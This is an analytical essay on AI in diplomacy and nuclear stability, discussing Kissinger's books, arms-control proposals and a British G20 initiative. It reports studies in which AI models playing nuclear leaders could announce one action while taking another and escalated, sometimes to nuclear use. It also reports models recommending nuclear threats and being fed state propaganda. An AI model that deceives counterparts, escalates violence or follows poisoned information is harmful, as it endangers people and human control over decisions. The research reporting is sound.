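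Other people may also corrupt the information a model relies on. Slunkin cites a 2025 test by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, in which ten leading AI tools repeated false claims from a pro-Kremlin network 33 per cent of the time. Current tools may do better or worse, but a state preparing for talks has an obvious motive to feed false information to its opponent's software. RSIS's *The Role of AI in Modern Diplomacy* (2025), a Singaporean commentary co-written by a practising mediator, warns that manipulated models could recommend bad strategies or misread an adversary's intentions.

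Using AI also risks leaks. Every outside service connected to a ministry's system is a possible way in for an attacker, and Diplo alone has close to 500 such connections, according to Digital Watch's summary of the January webinar. Users can also give secrets away without any attack. An envoy who asked a foreign company's model about the least his government would accept would be trusting that company to keep the information secret. Dmitriev recommended Russian models for preparing negotiations, but the Russian news site APN pointed out that he had recently described discussing Russia with Grok, which is American.

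Trust between negotiators is harder to study. RSIS gives the example of Henry Kissinger and Zhou Enlai, whose personal rapport helped bring the United States and China together in the 1970s. It argues that no algorithm could have replicated their secret talks. But both governments also feared the Soviet Union, and it is hard to know from a single case how much the rapport added to that shared interest.

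Some of what diplomats call rapport may be behaviour that software can copy. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a competition in which AI agents, following instructions written by human entrants, bargained with one another more than 180,000 times. Agents that were "cold or ruthless tended to perform worse", according to MIT Sloan. Warm wording evidently helps even with no person on either side. A model cannot so easily copy a record of promises kept. If a foreign minister has twice honoured a private assurance to her own disadvantage, her counterpart has a reason to believe the next one, and a friendly message from a machine does not provide that reason.

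Without this kind of trust, states can miss agreements. If State B in the earlier example expects State A to break its word, it will refuse the deal even though the figures favour accepting it, and searching for better packages will not help.

The third worry, about the other side's AI, so far rests on reasoning and experience. If one side knows that the other has asked a model to tilt each draft towards its own position, as Dmitriev recommends, it has reason to search every harmless-looking clause for a hidden advantage, probably with a model of its own. This checking may take up the time saved in drafting. Negotiators may also stop offering tentative concessions if they think software is recording and analysing them. Slunkin expects that future models may read faces for emotion and deceit during meetings, which would give people another reason to say less.

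Kurbalija defended private talks by saying that diplomacy "needs space to breathe". He was speaking about social media and public broadcasts, but his defence applies here too. The parties could agree at the start what they may record and which tools they may use, much as they already agree on confidentiality. Compliance would be hard to check, since a delegation can run a model in its hotel.

### A missing "the"

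Political judgment is deciding what to do when the facts leave several defensible choices. In *Diplomacy in the Age of AI Agents*, Pérez-Hernández says it includes knowing when to push, when to concede and when ambiguity helps the negotiation. He is a serving diplomat and is enthusiastic about AI, but he considers this ability irreplaceable.

UN Security Council Resolution 242 is a hard test of that claim. The Council adopted it unanimously in November 1967, five months after Israel captured Sinai, Gaza, the West Bank, East Jerusalem and the Golan Heights. The English text calls for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict", in a settlement that would also give every state in the area secure and recognised borders. Israel has argued that the text does not require it to leave all the territories, because the drafters left out "the" and "all". Arab governments have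 argued that it does, citing the preamble, which rules out acquiring territory by war. The French version has *des territoires occupés*, which most readers take to mean "from *the* occupied territories".

A tool that looked for unclear wording would flag the phrase, and correcting it would probably have destroyed the agreement. Israel and the United States would have opposed "all the territories", while the Arab states and the Soviet Union would have opposed "some of the territories". The United States and the Soviet Union could each veto a resolution. Only the vague version was acceptable to both sides, because each could judge it by its own reading. Deliberate ambiguity can thus produce an agreement that would otherwise be missed, without any new concession.

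Making the delegations settle the ambiguity would have been dangerous, but pointing it out would have done no harm by itself, since they had already argued about this wording. A delegation today could safely have a private assistant compare the English and French texts, then decide to leave the difference alone. But if a shared drafting system proposed a clarification to everyone, each government would have to accept or reject it, and the resolution would probably fail.

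AI can recognise useful ambiguity in some cases. A current model can explain the dispute over Resolution 242 and may well advise leaving a similar phrase open. It is harder to decide whether an agreement is worth the disputes its ambiguity may cause. Egypt and Israel later built on the resolution in the peace that returned Sinai to Egypt, yet governments still disagree about what it requires in the West Bank. Nobody can test whether clearer wording in 1967 would have led to a better result. Advice on such a choice is therefore very hard to check, whether it comes from a model or a diplomat, so it is important that the person who chooses has a mandate and can be held responsible.

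The same problem arises in speech. Grigory Karasin, a former Russian ambassador to Britain, says from experience that AI will not be able to replace interpreters at diplomatic talks, according to RT. Slunkin, judging by the speed of recent progress, thinks that within a few years it could replace staff who translate and interpret. A fair test would have to include phrases that the speaker left vague on purpose, because an interpreting system could translate every word fluently and still do damage by making such a phrase clear.

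### Who learns the job, and who signs

Pérez-Hernández illustrates why diplomats might come to rely too much on AI. He imagines agents that follow parallel meetings, annotate new drafts and prepare analysis for the capital while the diplomat sits in another room. He says three diplomats with such agents could do work that used to require fifteen. But he also warns that dependence could weaken a diplomat's ability to write, analyse and think under pressure.

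Of these two dangers, over-reliance has the stronger evidence. People in the persuasion experiments were poor at recognising false claims, so a diplomat probably cannot count on sensing when a briefing is wrong. The best counterargument is that ministers have always depended on briefings they could not fully check, and that a ministry can require sources and train people to question the AI's output. Diplo attempts such training by having diplomats build small AI applications.

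Warnings that diplomats will lose skills are so far based mainly on experience. Junior diplomats learn partly by drafting cables and having a senior colleague criticize them harshly. If software writes the cables, junior diplomats will save time but may lose that training. A ministry with the "bare minimum" of staff would still need senior negotiators but would have few juniors to train for the role.

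AI could also teach. The coached debaters came closer to the AI's performance than uncoached debaters had in a separate experiment, though the coaching may not explain the whole difference. Such practice might replace some of what juniors now learn from routine drafting. The AI Negotiation Forum, in *From AI Adoption to Workflow Integration*, treats the matter as unsettled. After a first meeting in January 2026, the forum is surveying practitioners and asking what happens to human judgement and negotiating experience as AI becomes part of the work. Negotiators may not notice a skill fading until they need it, so testing them without the software would be more informative than a survey.

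Pérez-Hernández also worries that drafts will converge. If every delegation uses similar tools, they may all frame a problem the same way, and multilateral talks would lose some of the differences that make them productive. *LLM Rationalis?* offers a little evidence for this, since it found limited variety in the models' strategies, but it did not study treaty drafting. Similar wording can also help. Diplomats already share a code in which "took note of" is neutral and "welcomed" implies approval, and common phrasing makes it easier to see where two texts agree. Convergence does harm when delegations use the same wording despite having different interests, or when a view such as the Namibian delegate's appeal to Ubuntu is lost before anyone hears it. Locally trained models, as Kurbalija proposes, might preserve more of those differences.

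Accountability is harder to maintain when AI drafts the cables. Pérez-Hernández notes that diplomats put their names on the cables they send. A ministry can easily keep that rule for AI drafts, and ambassadors have long signed reports that their juniors wrote. But an ambassador could ask the junior how he knew something, and had time to read the report. If three people now produce the work of fifteen, each is answerable for five people's worth of analysis. They will have to leave some of it unread or give up part of the time that AI was supposed to save.

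## Strategic stability: the argument of Kissinger and his co-authors

Henry Kissinger spent his last years arguing that AI could upset the arrangements that had kept nuclear rivals from fighting each other. He had helped build those arrangements as US national security adviser and secretary of state. He wrote *The Age of AI* (2021) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. He wrote *Genesis* (2024), published a year after his death, with Schmidt and Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive.

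Both books deal with strategic stability, in which rival powers have little incentive to strike first or escalate a crisis. Together they cover AI that advises leaders, AI that negotiates between states and AI that controls weapons. A claim about one of these uses does not settle the others, since a model that gives a president sound advice could still be very dangerous to connect to a missile.

### Counting missiles and having time to think

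Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening the attacker with losses far greater than anything it could gain. Kissinger and Allison (2023) explain in *The Path to AI Arms Control* that the threat works only if the other side believes a state is able and willing to carry it out. In 1962, US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union might kill 62 million Americans even after a successful American first strike.

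Better missile tracking and defences can weaken deterrence. Suppose, to use invented figures, that each side has 1,000 missiles and a surprise attack would destroy 90 per cent of the other side's. The victim would have 100 left, easily enough to deter an attack. If better tracking raises the share destroyed to 99 per cent, only 10 survive, and if defences stop nine of those, only one gets through. The attacker might then think it could win, and the victim has a reason to fire before it loses its missiles. Partly to avoid this situation, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences.

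Such limits were acceptable because each side could check the other's numbers. Missile launchers are large and stay visible for years, so satellites could photograph them, and the two governments informally agreed not to interfere with each other's surveillance.

Leaders also needed time. A missile could cross the world in about 30 minutes, but a crisis could last much longer. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, puts the recorded meetings of President Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban Missile Crisis at 43 hours. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, used the time to work out a trade. The Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba, and the United States promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey.

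### How AI could weaken both

*The Age of AI* argues that software makes military strength much harder to count. Gardels, in *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, quotes the book's questions about how much superiority still matters, and how much inferiority would matter if both sides used everything they had. In the missile example, the improvement from 90 to 99 per cent could come entirely from better tracking software. Satellites would not detect the change, so the other side would have to guess whether 100 or 10 of its missiles would survive.

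The owner of an AI system may not know exactly what it will do. At a Council on Foreign Relations event in December 2021, Schmidt described AI as imprecise, constantly changing and unable to explain its own actions. He and Kissinger gave the example of halicin, an antibiotic that researchers found with AI without knowing why it worked. Generals cannot test software in a real nuclear crisis the way doctors can test a drug before prescribing it. According to Gizmodo's account of the book, deterrence and disarmament both depend on predicting what the other side is thinking, so unpredictable systems undermine both.

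AI also speeds up decisions. Schmidt was most worried about a computer starting a war because of a false warning, and he noted that a cyberwar might leave no time for people to decide. If one side automates its response, the other has a reason to do the same, although both might be safer with slower systems. A deal to keep both sides' systems slow would then be in the zone of agreement, provided each side could trust the other to keep it.

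As Gardels recounts them, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher ask rival powers to do the following:

- Leaders should talk to each other regularly, before a crisis begins.
- The leading cyber and AI powers should compare their military doctrines, so that each understands the other's motives and red lines.
- Nuclear states should review how well their command and early-warning systems would withstand a cyberattack.
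- The major technological powers should agree on ways to maximise decision time when tension is high.
- People should keep the final decision on using advanced weapons, and no AI that acts faster than people should take irreversible strategic action.
- The major AI powers should stop others from acquiring AI for unacceptably destructive purposes, using diplomacy and the threat of force.

A government could take some of these steps alone, such as protecting its early-warning systems. Comparing doctrines is riskier. Kissinger acknowledged at the 2021 event that a state warning a rival about a danger might teach the rival something it had not yet developed. States A and B in the bargaining example faced a similar dilemma over disclosure.

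### From a danger to a possible peacemaker

Kissinger finished the last chapter of *Genesis* the week before he died in November 2023, according to EDRM's *Henry Kissinger and His Last Book*. The month *Genesis* appeared, Foreign Affairs published an essay by the same three authors, Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie (2024). *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* is much more hopeful about AI in diplomacy than the 2021 book was.

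Kissinger and his co-authors write that AI is "immune to fear and favor" and that its advice could make leaders' strategic decisions more objective. They expect the world to stay somewhat stable as long as people remain the main actors and AI informs and advises them. They fear a dangerous loss of balance if AI systems become practically independent political, diplomatic and military actors.

The remedy proposed in 2021 was for leaders of states to talk to each other. In the later essay, the three men imagine machines "negotiating peace" and finding "globally optimal solutions" that reconcile competing interests. Machines might even carefully calculate how to divide territory that states would otherwise fight over. They think people may accept an impartial machine much as a divorcing couple accepts a mediator. They add that it would crush human pride to learn that a solution had always existed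 and nobody had thought of it.

This is about the boldest form of the claim that AI could find agreements that states miss, and the essay cites no actual dispute as evidence. A "globally optimal" settlement needs a common scale for everyone's interests and honest information about them, and earlier sections showed how hard both are to get. The divorce comparison also leaves out the court, which can enforce a settlement if one spouse breaks it. The essay does not explain whether the machines would support negotiators or governments would delegate the talks to them.

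The position on weapons changed less. The 2021 book gave people final responsibility for using advanced weapons, and the 2024 essay calls human subjectivity "essential for the responsible exercise of force". One reason is that pain and awareness of their own weakness have made people stop fighting. An AI without them might keep fighting unless it was told when to stop. The three men also warn that people may find it hard to admit that they have given machines too much power.

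### Testing the nuclear analogy

While working on *Genesis*, Kissinger wrote *The Path to AI Arms Control* with Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist. They argue that even bitter rivals can find shared interests, as Washington and Moscow did in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They wanted Presidents Biden and Xi to meet privately about AI, with advice from American and Chinese scientists, and later wanted to see an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites. They also acknowledge that AI differs from nuclear weapons in that private companies lead its development, it is digital and so harder to observe, and it advances too fast for lengthy negotiations.

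The most obvious difficulty is probably that anyone who gets hold of a finished AI model can copy the file, while building a bomb takes a large industrial operation. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says a ban on all military uses of AI is probably infeasible because the technology is so widely available. The best reply is that training the most advanced models still takes huge numbers of chips, which governments can count. But this shows only who could train a powerful model, not what anyone does with it, and the 2024 essay notes that many small models may match a large one. Chip controls therefore do more to slow the spread of AI than to show whether a missile system uses it.

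Private ownership seems easier to handle. Governments can regulate companies at home and then make promises to one another about those rules. International inspectors already visit privately owned chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It may be harder to make a government restrain companies it sees as a national advantage.

Verification is the weakest part of the analogy. Whether a drone needs a person's permission to fire may depend on one software setting, which its owner could change within hours of an inspection. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes regular reports on AI in nuclear operations, independent audits, and automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI from escalating to nuclear use. Audits would help, but they require a government to show outsiders some of its most secret systems.

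*Genesis* proposes a joint US–Chinese protocol and a supranational body that could license AI production facilities. Reiss, a former American diplomat, found these proposals the most interesting part of the book, but in *Time is running out to tackle the dangers posed by AI* (2025) he asks how such a body would ensure compliance and punish violators. The licensing body is also hard to reconcile with Kissinger's essay with Allison, which rejected a global governing body for AI because leading states would not subordinate their sovereignty to it. They compared such a body to a 1946 American plan to put atomic weapons under a UN authority, which the Soviet Union refused.

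Another objection is political. The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* asks how Washington can persuade Beijing to help stop the spread of dangerous AI while restricting China's own access to technology. Kissinger and Allison's history gives a partial answer, since the superpowers agreed on some limits while both still sought superiority. But even treaties on weapons that can be counted do not always last. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs' *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* notes that the United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 and that Russia later suspended its participation in New START. The paper still finds useful lessons in the nuclear experience.

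AI may not upset deterrence as much as the books suggest. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that AI's effect will depend fundamentally on second-strike capabilities, the forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. If both sides have submarines that nobody can find, secret improvements in other software matter less, but AI that could find the submarines would be a much bigger problem.

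The one narrow agreement states have reached came in November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that a human must always be in the nuclear chain of command. The agreement is hard to verify, but it may need less checking than a limit on missiles, because neither government wants software to start a nuclear war by mistake. A government would be more tempted to cheat if it feared that an attack could kill its leaders before they ordered retaliation.

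### Models in simulated crises

Payne's experiment tested what happens when AI models make the decisions themselves. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear superpowers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear attack. They could announce one action and take another.

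No model gave in or withdrew, although some reduced the level of violence. Threats provoked escalation more often than they produced compliance. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but did happen. Deadlines changed the results greatly. In games against the other models, Claude won all six without a deadline but only two of six with one. GPT-5.2 won none of four without a deadline but six of eight with one, and under deadlines it became willing to use nuclear weapons when it was about to lose.

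The deadlines limited how long a crisis lasted, not how long a model could think, so this result does not clearly support the books' concern about decision time. There were also few games, and each had to have a winner, which may have discouraged compromise. No people played the same crises for comparison. A simulation also cannot reproduce the fear of killing millions, or the allies and officials who would try to stop a real leader.

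Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested AI models on a task closer to giving advice. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, and the researchers varied which country was deciding and added sentences that increased the pressure. Eight models recommended an action from a fixed list five times for each prompt, giving about 380,000 answers.

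In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of GLM's nuclear recommendations were threats. All five answers to the same prompt agreed in only 43 per cent of cases, even though only the order of the options had changed. A minister who asked once would not know that the same model might recommend something else if asked again.

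The results are also evidence against the idea that AI is immune to favour. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, in otherwise identical scenarios. Jensen and colleagues caution that giving countries different advice may be strategically appropriate. But they also cite an earlier evaluation, based on UN Security Council records, in which models generally favoured Western countries and disfavoured Russia. Russia would have good reason to reject such a model as a mediator.

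The benchmark has no correct answers, and its multiple-choice format cannot show how a leader would use the advice. Companies have released newer models since both studies, so the exact rates may be out of date. Neither study had two sides negotiate a settlement, so neither tested the 2024 hope that machines could act as peacemakers.

### Reviewers and industry ties

Reviewers have complained that the books offer few answers. Diplomatic Courier's *Humanity in the Age of AI* makes this complaint about the 2021 book. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2024) calls *Genesis* "a frustrating book", but says it is mostly correct that AI is a big deal.

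The Nation's *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise* was harsher about *The Age of AI* and accused Kissinger and Schmidt of believing the industry's hype. It described AI's great payoff as always around the corner, but progress since then has made that look wrong. Its stronger criticism, taken from the reviewer Marc Rotenberg, is that the book treats the spread of AI as inevitable. The book warns that failing to use a system that outperforms people may come to seem "perverse or even negligent", and a general could use that argument to justify the automation the book wants to restrain.

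Schmidt still owned about 1 per cent of Google's stock, according to The Nation. He also led the US National Security Commission on AI. Kissinger and Allison recommend that commission as a model for a new one but don't mention his role. CSIS's *Book Launch* (2024) lists Mundie as an adviser to OpenAI. These ties don't make the argument about hidden weapons wrong, and it is not obvious which way they would bias it. Warnings about AI could lead to rules that cost the industry money, while a licensing system could protect the biggest companies from new competitors.

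### Britain's proposal

In 2021 Schmidt said that no diplomatic discussions about automatic weapons were taking place, and he wanted them to begin before a disaster happened. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Britain is presenting itself as an honest broker.

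The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), sets out four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should do good and be kept from bad actors. These aims mostly concern companies, not armies, so even a successful compact might not restrict AI weapons.

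Leaving "control" deliberately vague would help Britain get signatures but make violations hard to identify. Independent checks would be harder to agree on, because the United States and China would have to let outsiders examine the companies each relies on to stay ahead of the other.
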